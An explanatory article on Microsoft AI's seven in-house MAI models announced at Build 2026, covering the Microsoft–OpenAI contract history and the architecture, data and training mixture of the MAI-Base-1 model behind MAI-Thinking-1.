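# Microsoft's seven in-house MAI models, announced at Build 2026

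## What did Microsoft announce at Build 2026?

Microsoft AI (MAI) is the Microsoft division that trains the company's own artificial intelligence models. On 2 June 2026, its chief executive, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, announced seven models in a keynote at Build, Microsoft's annual conference for software developers. Two of the models write text and code, two make and edit images, and three convert speech to text or text to speech. The keynote transcript, Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), dates from the first day of the conference, which ran on 2 and 3 June according to a later Microsoft round-up (2026).

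Before Build 2026, Microsoft was better known for selling other companies' language models. Its Copilot assistants ran on OpenAI's GPT series, and The AI Economy's *Microsoft's MAI Slate Just Became a Real Portfolio* called the company "the most prominent buyer of someone else's intelligence".

The table lists the seven models as they stood on the day of the announcement. Sizes are in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Active parameters are the ones a model uses on any one piece of text. Suleyman gave sizes only for the two text models.

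| Model | Task | Size | Availability on 2 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Reasoning, mathematics and software engineering | 35 billion active parameters, about 1 trillion in total | Private preview on Microsoft Foundry, on request |
| MAI-Code-1-Flash | Writing and editing code | 5 billion active, 137 billion in total | Gradual rollout in GitHub Copilot, starting with about 10% of individual users |
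| MAI-Image-2.5 | Generating and editing images | Not given in the keynote | PowerPoint and Foundry, with OneDrive following |
| MAI-Image-2.5-Flash | The same, for fast, high-volume work | Not given in the keynote | As for MAI-Image-2.5 |
| MAI-Transcribe-1.5 | Turning recorded speech into text in 43 languages | Not given in the keynote | Foundry, with Copilot, Teams, GitHub and Dynamics 365 following |
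| MAI-Voice-2 | Reading text aloud in 15 languages | Not given in the keynote | Available |
| MAI-Voice-2-Flash | The same, at lower cost and with less delay | Not given in the keynote | "Coming soon" |

Windows Central's *Microsoft launches seven in‑house AI models to cut developer costs* (2026) pointed out that some of the seven models are variants of the same base. MAI-Image-2.5-Flash and MAI-Voice-2-Flash are cheaper, faster versions of MAI-Image-2.5 and MAI-Voice-2. MAI-Code-1-Flash has the same suffix, but the list includes no larger version of it. Microsoft's main blog post for the conference and several press reports called this same model MAI-Code-1.

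Only the reasoning and coding models started new product lines. The AI Economy dates the voice line to August 2025, the previous image model to March 2026, and the previous transcription model, which covered 25 languages, to April 2026. Microsoft AI had already announced MAI-Image-2.5 on 26 May, a week before Build, in *MAI-Image-2.5 launches at No. 3 on Arena* (2026). At Build, Microsoft announced the Flash variant, image editing and the model's use in Microsoft products.

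One of the seven models, MAI-Voice-2-Flash, had not been released when Microsoft announced it. Suleyman's launch post, *Building a hill-climbing machine* (2026), described it as "coming soon", but Microsoft's main conference post (2026) described both voice models as available, and Thurrott's *Build 2026* (2026) repeated this. Microsoft AI released the model on 23 July (*Introducing MAI-Image-2.5-Pro and MAI-Voice-2-Flash*, 2026).

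### How the models work

MAI-Thinking-1 and MAI-Code-1-Flash are language models, which produce an answer by repeatedly predicting the next token in a text. A token is a word or part of a word, and providers usually charge by the token. The flagship model has a vocabulary of 200,019 tokens, according to Microsoft AI's technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026).

A "dense" network uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture of experts saves computing by splitting part of the network into many small sub-networks, called experts, and using only a few of them for each token. MAI-Thinking-1 has 78 layers, and every other layer contains 512 experts. For each token, a router selects 8 of the 512. The active parameters are those in the selected experts and in the parts of the network that always run. They total 34.7 billion out of 962 billion, or about 3.6%. Microsoft rounds the two counts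 to 35 billion and 1 trillion.

The active parameter count largely determines how much computing each token takes, while the total determines how much memory the machines need. Microsoft calls MAI-Thinking-1 "medium-sized" based on its active count, but storing its trillion parameters takes more memory than that label suggests. In the keynote, Suleyman also gave only the active count for the coding model, which he described as having "just 5B parameters". Microsoft AI's *MAI-Code-1-Flash model card* (2026), the data sheet released with the model, lists 137 billion parameters in total. Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash Model Card* (2026), which covers the model's August successor, lists both counts, with 138 billion parameters in total and 5 billion active.

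MAI-Thinking-1 is the Microsoft AI division's first reasoning model. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before giving its final answer. MAI-Thinking-1 adjusts how much it reasons to the difficulty of the prompt, according to Microsoft's Foundry catalogue entry, *MAI-Thinking-1*. It accepts and produces only text.

MAI-Thinking-1 has a context window of 256K, meaning it can take into account up to roughly 256,000 tokens of text at once. *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's launch post, equates this with a 600-page document. The AI Economy printed 128K, and *MAI-Thinking-1*, a page on Microsoft's showcase site Foundry Labs, gives 200K. The most reliable figure is 256K, which appears in the keynote, the technical report, the launch model card and the Foundry catalogue. The Foundry Labs page also differs from the launch material on a mathematics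 score, and its writer may have been working from an earlier version of the model. The catalogue caps the model's output at 64,000 tokens.

Microsoft first pre-trained the model to predict the next token in 30 trillion tokens of web text, code, books, academic papers and news, with each error leading to a small correction of its parameters. Mid-training continued this process on another 3.55 trillion tokens, with more weight on science, mathematics and code. Microsoft then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, each attempt is rewarded according to its success, and training adjusts the parameters to favour the attempts that earned more. If the task is to repair a program, the reward might depend on whether the repaired program passes its tests.

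According to its model card, the coding model started from MAI-Thinking-1's mid-training checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained network, which Microsoft AI then trained on programming work inside GitHub Copilot's own software. The card doesn't explain how the coding model, with 137 billion parameters, came from a network about seven times as large.

Distillation is a quicker way to make a capable model, by training it on the outputs of another model, usually a stronger one. Suleyman told the Build audience that MAI-Thinking-1 had been through "zero distillation", and Microsoft made this a main selling point. Distillation concerns the material a model learns from, while architecture is the layout of its network, so Windows Central's conclusion that the new models were "original architectures" does not follow from the lack of distillation. Microsoft AI's technical report credits parts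 of MAI-Thinking-1's layout to published designs from other companies, including Google's Gemma 3.

The image models use a different technique. MAI-Image-2.5 is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and transforms it step by step into a picture that fits the user's description, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.5 Model Card* (2026). It can also alter an existing picture, for instance by replacing an object or changing the wording on a sign. MAI-Transcribe-1.5 transcribes finished recordings, and Microsoft promised a version for live speech later. According to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (2026), MAI-Voice-2 reads text aloud in a voice from a licensed library or, for customers Microsoft has approved, one modelled on a clip of 5 to 60 seconds.

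### Who could use them

Microsoft offers the models mainly through Microsoft Foundry, a service within Azure, its cloud computing business. Developers use Foundry to rent models, adapt them and build them into their own software. Foundry also carries models from other companies, including Anthropic's Claude models, which became generally available there in the same month as Build.

MAI-Thinking-1 arrived on Foundry in private preview, so customers had to ask for access. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* directed them to a form for registering interest. Most developers in the audience at Build therefore could not try the model that got most of the attention there. In the 8 June version of its launch post, Microsoft AI promised a public preview "soon" on MAI Playground, its site for trying out its models. By 12 August, ten weeks after the keynote, it had opened a public preview on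 Foundry and rewritten the post, *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026), to say so. A public preview is open to any customer but is still a trial stage before general availability.

MAI-Code-1-Flash reached ordinary users sooner, through GitHub Copilot, an assistant sold by GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary where programmers store and share code. Many people use Copilot inside Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. Suleyman said in the keynote that the model was rolling out that day as one of the editor's default models. According to a footnote to the transcript, the rollout started with about 10% of individual users. GitHub (2026) announced a gradual expansion over the following weeks across the Free, Pro, Pro+ and Max plans, and added the Student plan to the notice on 5 June. Once the rollout reached them, users could choose the model by name, or Copilot's automatic setting might send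 their request to it. Suleyman also mentioned a version for Copilot's command-line tool, which was planned for a later phase.

Suleyman also promised to distribute MAI models through OpenRouter, Fireworks AI and Baseten, three outside companies that host models for developers. This would let developers "tune the weights" themselves, changing the models' parameters through further training. He presented this as a first for the MAI models.

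### What Microsoft said the models were for

Microsoft claimed three benefits for the family, the most immediate being lower cost. Its conference post advertised MAI-Thinking-1's "low-token cost", and Suleyman presented the coding model as cheaper than Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and the image models as offering the best quality for the money. Microsoft gave no price for MAI-Thinking-1 in the keynote or the launch posts. The coding model's launch model card listed pricing as "To be finalized", although the keynote's footnotes cited a rate in GitHub Copilot.

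Suleyman spent the most time on control. He described the training data as clean, commercially licensed and traceable, so that a company could know what had gone into the model it was using. But he spent longer on what customers could do with a model afterwards. Microsoft opened a private preview of Frontier Tuning, a service that trains an MAI model further on a customer's own documents and working methods. This training takes place in a reinforcement learning environment, a simulated workplace with tasks and scoring, which Suleyman likened to a private gym. The customer keeps the resulting model, and Suleyman contrasted this with renting a shared model "that learns from everyone".

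Microsoft also agreed to build a medical model with the Mayo Clinic, the American hospital group, using Mayo's clinical expertise and patient data stripped of identifying details. Mayo will own the model and use it first in its own hospitals. Other organisations are to get it through Foundry once it has been validated.

The remaining benefit was self-sufficiency. Suleyman wrote in the launch post that Microsoft AI built every component of the system itself, from the network's design to the training software, for "long term self-sufficiency for Microsoft and our partners". Microsoft is also adapting the models to Maia 200, a chip it designed, and Suleyman reported that running them on it gave 1.4 times the performance per watt. He calls the whole system of data, training, testing and safety checks a "hill-climbing machine", meant to produce a better model with each cycle. The stated goal is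 "humanist superintelligence", very capable AI that stays under human control.

Windows Central stated the self-sufficiency claim more bluntly in its headline, saying Microsoft was moving to reduce its reliance on OpenAI. Suleyman did not say that on stage or in the launch post, where OpenAI's models came up only as competitors.

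## Why did OpenAI's largest backer build its own models?

Microsoft chose to depend on OpenAI because its executives judged in 2019 that OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than the alternatives. By early 2023, Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in the company. Supplying OpenAI with computing power left less for Microsoft's own AI teams, and the contract came to limit what those teams could train. An agreement in October 2025 removed most of that limit, and Suleyman announced the seven models seven months later.

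### Money for a licence, 2019 to 2023

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which agreed to move its services to Azure. Microsoft (2019) described itself as OpenAI's "preferred partner" for bringing new AI technologies to market. OpenAI (2019) named Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider and planned to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The contract let OpenAI's board cut off Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology by deciding that OpenAI had reached AGI, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*.

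Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft made more of the terms public. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 court documents, a partial record that Musk's side had selected to support his claims. Microsoft's $1 billion made up 85% of the limited partners' money, which gave it an effective veto over major decisions such as changing OpenAI's structure. In 2020 Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, and in March 2021 it agreed to invest up to $2 billion more, which it did not disclose until 2023.

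GeekWire also reports that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to chief executive Satya Nadella and co-founder Bill Gates in June 2019 that he had become "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft trailed Google in training models. Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own models, but Scott and Nadella disagreed and prevailed.

The next large agreement came in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Microsoft (2023) called the investment "multibillion" without giving a figure, and Quartz (2026) puts it at $10 billion. OpenAI (2023) confirmed that Azure remained the exclusive cloud for its research, its products and its API, which other companies' software uses to call OpenAI's models. Microsoft could build those models into its own products and sell access to the models through Azure.

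OpenAI also paid Microsoft a share of its revenue, which The Decoder, citing The Information, put at 20%. Microsoft was aiming for a $92 billion return on its investment, according to planning documents from early 2023 that Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported from the trial. The Decoder says a second AGI clause, added that year, was tied to the same sum. Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights if OpenAI's board found that OpenAI's AI could generate the maximum profits owed to investors, even if it had not yet earned them.

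Neither company's 2023 statement disclosed any limit on the models Microsoft could train on its own. Microsoft's statement emphasised that each side could "independently commercialize" the results. The limit became public in 2025, when The Decoder relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the contract barred Microsoft from developing its own AGI until 2030. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) added that the deal had also capped the size of model Microsoft could train, measured by the amount of computing used in training. In the article, Suleyman called this "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale. Microsoft could still build smaller models, and it built some.

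### How the terms loosened

Microsoft gave up some of its exclusivity with OpenAI before it gained any freedom. In January 2025, as OpenAI joined the Stargate data-centre project, Microsoft (2025) announced that it would no longer be OpenAI's automatic supplier of new computing capacity. It kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it the business before going elsewhere. The licence, the revenue sharing and Azure's exclusive rights to OpenAI's API continued under a contract due to run until 2030.

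OpenAI then needed Microsoft's consent to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose alongside profit. A funding round led by SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the change by the end of 2025. Microsoft held out for the removal of the AGI clause and for rights lasting beyond 2030, according to The Decoder.

It got a good part of both. Under the agreement of 28 October 2025, set out by OpenAI (2025), Microsoft's position was as follows:

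- **Stake:** about 27% of the new corporation, worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI's recent funding rounds had diluted it from 32.5%.
- **Licence:** rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models made after AGI. Rights to its confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if AGI came first.
- **Revenue and exclusivity:** the revenue share and Azure's API exclusivity would last until AGI. An independent panel, instead of OpenAI's board alone, would now have to verify any claim to have reached it.
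- **Cloud business:** OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal.
- **Its own training:** Microsoft could pursue AGI alone or with other companies.

The last of these came with the condition that if Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI, a limit on computing power would still apply until AGI arrived. OpenAI described the limit as well above what was then used to train the leading models, so it was unlikely to restrict Microsoft soon. But it gave Microsoft a contractual reason to keep OpenAI's technology out of its largest future models.

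The companies amended the agreement again on 27 April 2026, five weeks before Build. Microsoft kept its licence to 2032, but the licence became non-exclusive, and OpenAI could now sell all its products through any cloud (Microsoft, 2026). According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm that follows the company, the change followed a deal in which Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, nearly four times what Microsoft had put in by 2023. Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute that deal but took no legal action.

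In return, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue on the OpenAI products it resold, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, at the same percentage whatever progress it makes towards AGI, but the total is capped. The cap is reportedly $38 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026). The April announcement covered sales and payments but not Microsoft's training of its own models, so the October text remains the public basis for Microsoft's permission to compete.

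### From Inflection to MAI

Microsoft AI began as a products division. Nadella created it in March 2024 by hiring Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two founders of the chatbot start-up Inflection AI, along with most of its staff. Simonyan, who had worked on DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero, became chief scientist. Instead of buying Inflection, Microsoft paid about $650 million, including $620 million for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models, according to *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*.

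In *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*, Nadella (2024) put the new division in charge of the Copilot assistant, the Bing search engine and the Edge browser. He told staff that Microsoft's AI work would continue to build on "our most strategic and important partnership with OpenAI". The memo contained no plan for a rival flagship model.

Suleyman's team tried to build a model anyway. The Decoder reports that the team struggled to reproduce OpenAI's work, and that Suleyman complained for weeks, including to Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that OpenAI wasn't sharing what the contract required. His staff had trouble understanding techniques including chain-of-thought reasoning, which MAI-Thinking-1 would later use.

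Microsoft AI released its first public large language model, MAI-1-preview, in August 2025. It trained this mixture-of-experts model on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips and put it on LMArena, a site where people compare answers from unnamed models. The model entered the text ranking in 13th place, behind models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and several smaller companies. Microsoft planned to use it for some text tasks in Copilot. MAI-Voice-1, the first of the speech models, came out the same day, and the image generator MAI-Image-1 followed in October.

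All three came before the October agreement took effect, so Microsoft built them under the old limits. Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team on 6 November, nine days after the agreement. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) reports that he expected the team to take "a good year or two" to produce frontier models, the most advanced in the field.

Microsoft then separated this work from its consumer products. In March 2026 Nadella put Jacob Andreou in charge of Copilot, leaving Suleyman to concentrate on models. In an interview summarised in The Executive Brief's *Microsoft’s Mustafa Suleyman says superintelligence is near, but Microsoft must stand alone*, Suleyman traced the reorganisation to the October contract. He had spent the months since hiring researchers and assembling "clusters of sufficient scale to train frontier models". Microsoft released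 image and transcription models first that spring, including the lighter image generator MAI-Image-2-Efficient in April, and followed with the reasoning model at Build.

### What Microsoft stood to gain

Microsoft had wanted cheaper models before Suleyman arrived. OpenAI tried to build a more efficient model called Arrakis, which would have reduced the cost of running products such as the Bing chatbot. The Decoder reported that when Arrakis failed, Microsoft began developing its own cheaper models, including the small Phi series.

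By June 2026, Microsoft held a licence to OpenAI's models and had just stopped paying a revenue share on the ones it resold, so replacing one with an MAI model saved it little or nothing in royalties. The saving had to come mainly from computing, by using a smaller model wherever one was good enough. Microsoft also earns money when OpenAI does well, through its stake in OpenAI and its share of OpenAI's revenue. According to Quartz, a Microsoft executive testified that the company had collected about $9.5 billion in revenue through the relationship.

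The evidence is stronger that Microsoft worried about losing access to OpenAI's models. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, without consulting Microsoft. Murati phoned Nadella and Scott with the news 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. GeekWire found in the court record that Microsoft spent the following weekend preparing a new subsidiary to take in OpenAI's staff, at an estimated cost of $25 billion. Altman returned within days, so the subsidiary was not needed. Four months later Microsoft hired Suleyman because, according to The Decoder, it wanted to depend less on OpenAI. The AGI clause posed the same risk over a longer period, since OpenAI's board could have used it to cut Microsoft off from future models.

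Microsoft also guarded against losing OpenAI by finding another supplier. In September 2025 it added Anthropic's Claude models to Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for Word, Excel and other office software. Two months later it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buy $30 billion of Azure computing. Claude gave Microsoft a substitute if OpenAI's models became unavailable or fell behind. But Claude still belonged to another company, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology didn't reduce the cost of using it.

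The evidence that Microsoft built its own models to gain bargaining power is largely circumstantial. Its main leverage in the 2025 talks was its veto over OpenAI's restructuring. MAI-1-preview had been public for only two weeks when the companies signed their outline deal on 11 September, and it ranked 13th, too low to be much of a threat. The argument is more convincing for future talks. Microsoft has consented to the restructuring, so it can't use that veto again, and its licence expires in 2032. Good models of its own would put it in a better position to negotiate a new deal or do without one.

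Nadella and Suleyman have both emphasized ownership most. Testifying in the Musk case in May 2026, Nadella called the original investment a "one-way door", GeekWire reported from the court's audio feed. Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so its own AI teams did not get enough computing power. He acknowledged "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and outsourcing much of the core development, so he had wanted Microsoft to have access to the resulting intellectual property and to keep learning internally. Musk's lawyer also produced an email Nadella wrote in April 2022, when Microsoft was preparing to invest another $10 billion, saying he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on Microsoft for its personal computers' operating system, and Microsoft went on to dominate the industry.

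The email shows that Nadella saw the danger before ChatGPT existed and invested anyway. The MAI programme was therefore probably not a sudden reaction to a souring partnership. Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn in November 2025 that Microsoft AI had been working on a "self-sufficiency effort" for about a year, so it would have begun well before the contract allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI. The change that autumn expanded the scale he could aim for.

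After the October agreement, Suleyman said, "Microsoft needs to be self-sufficient in AI" (Dataconomy, *Microsoft gains AGI independence under new deal with OpenAI*, 2025). He wanted the company to train frontier models of every size on its own data and computing power. By Build, he was describing Microsoft as "set free" from OpenAI in a VentureBeat interview carried by NextGen Gadgets AI (*Microsoft AI chief says company was “set free” from OpenAI to pursue superintelligence*, 2026).

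Microsoft can be self-sufficient in this sense and still work with OpenAI. Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that Microsoft was now "free to pursue our own superintelligence and also work closely with them". He had good reason to want both, because by his own estimate the superintelligence team needed a year or two to produce frontier models, and Microsoft had secured the use of OpenAI's models for another seven years.

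## How was the base model behind MAI-Thinking-1 built?

MAI-Thinking-1 began as MAI-Base-1, a general model that only continues the text it receives. Building the base model set the network's size and running cost, and gave MAI-Thinking-1 most of its general knowledge. Nearly all the public detail about the base model comes from Microsoft AI's technical report.

### The network

MAI-Base-1 is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It represents each token as a list of 6,656 numbers and passes the list through 78 layers that each adjust it. In each layer, the attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part then processes each token by itself. After the last layer, the network computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary.

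Attention takes a lot of computation in long texts, because the network compares each token with every token before it. To reduce this, Microsoft used a method from Google's Gemma 3. Five out of every six layers use local attention, which is limited to a window of 512 tokens, and the sixth uses global attention, which covers the whole text. Of the model's 78 layers, 65 are local and 13 are global, so only 13 attend to all 262,144 tokens when the context window is full.

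The feed-forward parts alternate as well, with 39 dense layers and 39 expert layers. A token passes through an expert layer in four steps:

1. A router scores all 512 experts against the token's full list of 6,656 numbers and selects the best eight.
2. The layer compresses the list to 3,072 numbers.
3. It sends the compressed list to the chips that hold the eight experts, and each expert processes it.
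4. It combines the eight results, giving more weight to experts with higher scores, and expands the total back to 6,656 numbers.

Based on the published dimensions, each expert has about 47 million parameters, and the experts together hold about 942 billion of the model's 962 billion. Attention, the dense layers and everything else account for the remaining 20 billion or so. For any one token, the selected experts add about 15 billion to those 20 billion, which gives the 34.7 billion active parameters.

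The compression comes from Nvidia's *LatentMoE* (Elango, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026). Microsoft spreads each layer's experts over 64 chips, eight to a chip, so tokens constantly travel between chips. *LatentMoE* calculates that in a Qwen model with 128 experts per layer, under heavy load, moving the tokens would take about nine times as long as the experts' arithmetic. Compression shortens the lists, so less data travels between chips. The paper recommends using the saving for more experts, and Microsoft did so when it adopted the compression, going from selecting 4 of 192 experts to selecting 8 of 512.

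If the router sends too many tokens to a few experts, the chips that hold those experts become overloaded while the other chips wait. Microsoft added a penalty for uneven use to the training objective. It also found that the imbalance began in the first steps of training. A newly initialised attention layer roughly averages the tokens it covers, so the router receives similar inputs for all of them and sends them to the same experts. Microsoft set the attention layers' initial output to zero so that their influence would grow gradually. This improved both the balance between experts and the trained model.

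The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, is OpenAI's o200k_base. Microsoft's own tokenizers did somewhat better in some tests, but the company chose OpenAI's because Microsoft's tools already worked with it. This is a small exception to Suleyman's statement that Microsoft AI built every component itself. Using the tokenizer creates little continuing dependence on OpenAI, because a tokenizer is a fixed list of text fragments and the rules for applying them.

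### How Microsoft tested its choices

A change that helps a small network often does less for a large one, and Microsoft couldn't train a trillion-parameter model to test every idea. Instead, it tested ideas on a scaling ladder, a series of eight networks of the same design, running from 12 layers and 365 million active parameters to 78 layers and 35.6 billion. The number of layers determines almost every other dimension. Within an experiment, all the networks train on the same number of tokens per active parameter. If a change worked, Microsoft added it to the baseline for later experiments. MAI-Base-1 is the ladder's largest network, with its expert dimensions changed slightly to suit the software that moves data between chips.

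Microsoft scored the networks by log-perplexity, the average penalty a model incurs when predicting each next token of a text, so lower scores are better. It measured this on nearly 40 private collections of text, including Microsoft's own code and solutions to graduate-level science problems that it had commissioned. Measuring log-perplexity takes little compute and doesn't penalize a partly trained model for failing to follow an exam's format. Microsoft combined the scores with fixed weights of 50% for code, 17.5% each for mathematics and for other science and engineering, 10% for general knowledge and 5% for languages other than English. These weights shaped the model because Microsoft also used the combined score to choose the training data.

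To compare designs, Microsoft first fitted a curve to the baseline's results:

L = f(C) = A·C^(−α) + E

Here L is the log-perplexity and C is the cost of training. E is the penalty that would remain however much Microsoft spent, A sets the size of the part that training can remove, and α sets how quickly it shrinks. Suppose a new design reaches a log-perplexity of L′ at a cost of C′. Reading the curve backwards gives f⁻¹(L′), the amount the baseline would have to spend to do equally well. The efficiency gain is the ratio of the two costs:

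EG = f⁻¹(L′) / C′

As an example with invented numbers, let A = 1, α = 0.5 and E = 1, so the baseline's curve is L = 1/√C + 1. A new design uses 125 units of compute and reaches L = 1.08. The baseline reaches that value when 1/√C = 0.08, or C = 156.25. The efficiency gain is 156.25 / 125 = 1.25, so the baseline would need 25% more compute to match the new design.

The training needed to reach a given result can be measured in arithmetic operations or in hours. Microsoft usually counted operations, since a well-known design may run faster only because engineers have spent years optimising software for it. But a design that saves operations can still be slow on real chips. If the hypothetical design ran operations at 64% of the baseline's speed, its efficiency gain of 1.25 in operations would become 1.25 × 0.64 = 0.80 in time, and the baseline would reach the same result sooner.

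Microsoft faced this conflict when deciding where to put the experts. Many models have experts in every layer, so Microsoft compared that layout with its own alternating one on the four ladder networks from 12 to 30 layers. It adjusted the number and size of the experts to keep the ratio of total to active parameters similar. One version also had a shared expert, which processes every token.

| Layout | Efficiency gain in operations | Efficiency gain in time |
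|---|---|---|
| Experts in alternate layers, 8 of 512 (baseline) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Experts in every layer, 8 of 384 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Experts in every layer, 7 of 384 plus one shared | 1.03 | 0.82 |

The version with a shared expert was 3% better than Microsoft's alternating layout when measured by operations, but clearly worse when measured by time, because the alternating layout could match it in 82% of the hours. The ratio of the two measures suggests that both every-layer versions ran at roughly four-fifths of the alternating layout's speed. Microsoft chose the alternating layout, but the result depends on its software and chips, and the largest network in the comparison had 2.6 billion active parameters, less than a tenth of MAI-Base-1's.

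Amazon researchers Sarkar, Tang and Zha have since found a similar conflict by fitting their own curves to mixture-of-experts models (*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, 2026). When they counted only operations, the best design always left as large a share of its parameters idle as their data allowed. On a real cluster with a fixed number of days, the best design used a larger share of its parameters, because extremely sparse networks ran too slowly.

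Microsoft made a similar compromise on the number of experts. It chose 512 per layer to keep training and running costs down, even though its own measurements showed that 1,024 would have given a better model for the same number of operations. Compared with 256 experts, 512 gave an overall efficiency gain of about 1.19 and 1,024 gave about 1.35, with eight active in each case. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) supports the general pattern. Its lowest loss always came from the sparsest network, which activated 0.8% of its experts, compared with 1.6% in MAI-Base-1.

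MAI-Base-1 was the fifth major version of the design. The second version would have needed 69% more computing to do as well as the fourth. The fifth kept that efficiency gain and raised the active parameters from 23 billion to 35 billion.

### From web pages to training text

Microsoft prepared its own training text from web pages, PDFs, books, journals and public code on GitHub, instead of using training sets published by other developers. Its web crawler collected about 1.2 trillion pages. Filters for adult content, piracy and other unwanted material reduced these to 794 billion, and removing exact copies left 423 billion. Removing near-copies left about 190 billion, of which 73 billion were in English. Microsoft then scored the English pages for qualities such as accuracy and educational value and discarded the bottom 70%. After further checks, about 4.6 billion remained for the general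 web collection. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, supplied another 2.8 billion.

Standard software for extracting text from web pages often drops equations and program code. Microsoft therefore built a separate process for scientific pages, which splits each page into sections while keeping every equation and block of code whole. A language model then marks each section to keep or remove, but it cannot add any words. This process produced 680 billion tokens of English scientific text, including 76 billion tokens of mathematical text. For Wikipedia, Microsoft found that training on the raw markup worked better than on cleaned text, although the markup is about three times as long.

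Microsoft put so much work into removing duplicates because a large model can memorise text that is repeated in its training data instead of learning the general pattern. Exact copies are easy to find. To find near-copies, Microsoft compared short fingerprints of documents and treated any pair that was at least 80% similar as duplicates. It also looked for documents that matched in meaning but not in wording, such as thousands of students' answers to the same programming exercise. For this, it used a small Qwen model from Alibaba that converts each text into numbers representing its content, and kept only a few documents from each cluster of similar ones. When the same document appeared in two collections, Microsoft kept the copy from the collection it had ranked higher.

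The code collection contains both finished files and commits, which are records of the changes programmers made to files. Commits make up about 4.5 trillion of the collection's 7.4 trillion tokens. For each commit, the model receives the files as they were before the change and learns to predict only the change. This is much closer to repairing a program than predicting finished files is.

It is unclear how recent the training text is. Microsoft AI's model card for MAI-Thinking-1 gives a single cut-off of July 2025, while the technical report gives a different date for each source, from June 2025 for GitHub code to March 2026 for books and journals. Either way, the newest GitHub code in the training data predates the model's launch by about a year.

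### Choosing the mixture

To decide how much of each kind of text to use, Microsoft then trained several thousand small models on different mixtures and looked for the mixture with the best combined score. This method relies on the best mixture for a small model also being the best for a large one, and an expensive experiment on an earlier generation had shown that this can be false.

In that experiment, Microsoft trained two models with 23 billion active parameters on about 20 trillion tokens each. One mixture was about half code, and the other leaned towards science and mathematics. Results from small models had indicated that the science-heavy mixture would do better on scientific text. It did at first, but the code-heavy model overtook it midway through training. Microsoft traced the likely cause to two collections of good but repetitive scientific material, which made up 11.8% of the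 science-heavy mixture and only 0.3% of the other. A small model could apparently still learn from them after a larger one had learned all it could. By the usual estimate, the two runs together took nearly 90% as many operations as all of MAI-Base-1's pre-training.

Microsoft afterwards checked how each mixture's results changed with scale, instead of trusting the ranking at one size. For MAI-Base-1 it adjusted the proportions within each category and between categories in turn, and allowed no collection to repeat more than eight times. It then retrained the best few candidates with about 2.8 times as much computing, and the winner no longer changed with scale. The final mixture was as follows:

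| Source | Share of training | Tokens used (trillions) | Tokens available (trillions) | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 54.6% | 16.4 | 7.4 | 2.22 |
| Science and engineering | 15.8% | 4.7 | 2.2 | 2.17 |
| Other web text | 14.9% | 4.5 | 8.1 | 0.55 |
| Mathematics | 5.4% | 1.6 | 0.3 | 5.28 |
| Other PDFs | 4.7% | 1.4 | 2.7 | 0.53 |
| Books and journals | 3.1% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.65 |
| Other text not in English | 1.6% | 0.5 | 8.1 | 0.06 |

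More than three-quarters of the training was on code, science or mathematics. Microsoft had 29.2 trillion distinct tokens, almost enough for a 30-trillion-token run without repeats, but it chose to repeat the mathematics more than five times and leave most of the foreign-language text unused. Some foreign-language material does appear in the scientific and other categories. The resulting model is likely to be stronger at programming than at, for example, conversation in Swahili, as a direct result of the weights in Microsoft's combined score.

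### The training run

Microsoft trained MAI-Base-1 mainly in Phoenix, Arizona, on 8,192 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. The chips come in racks of 72. Microsoft used 64 from each rack and kept the other eight as spares.

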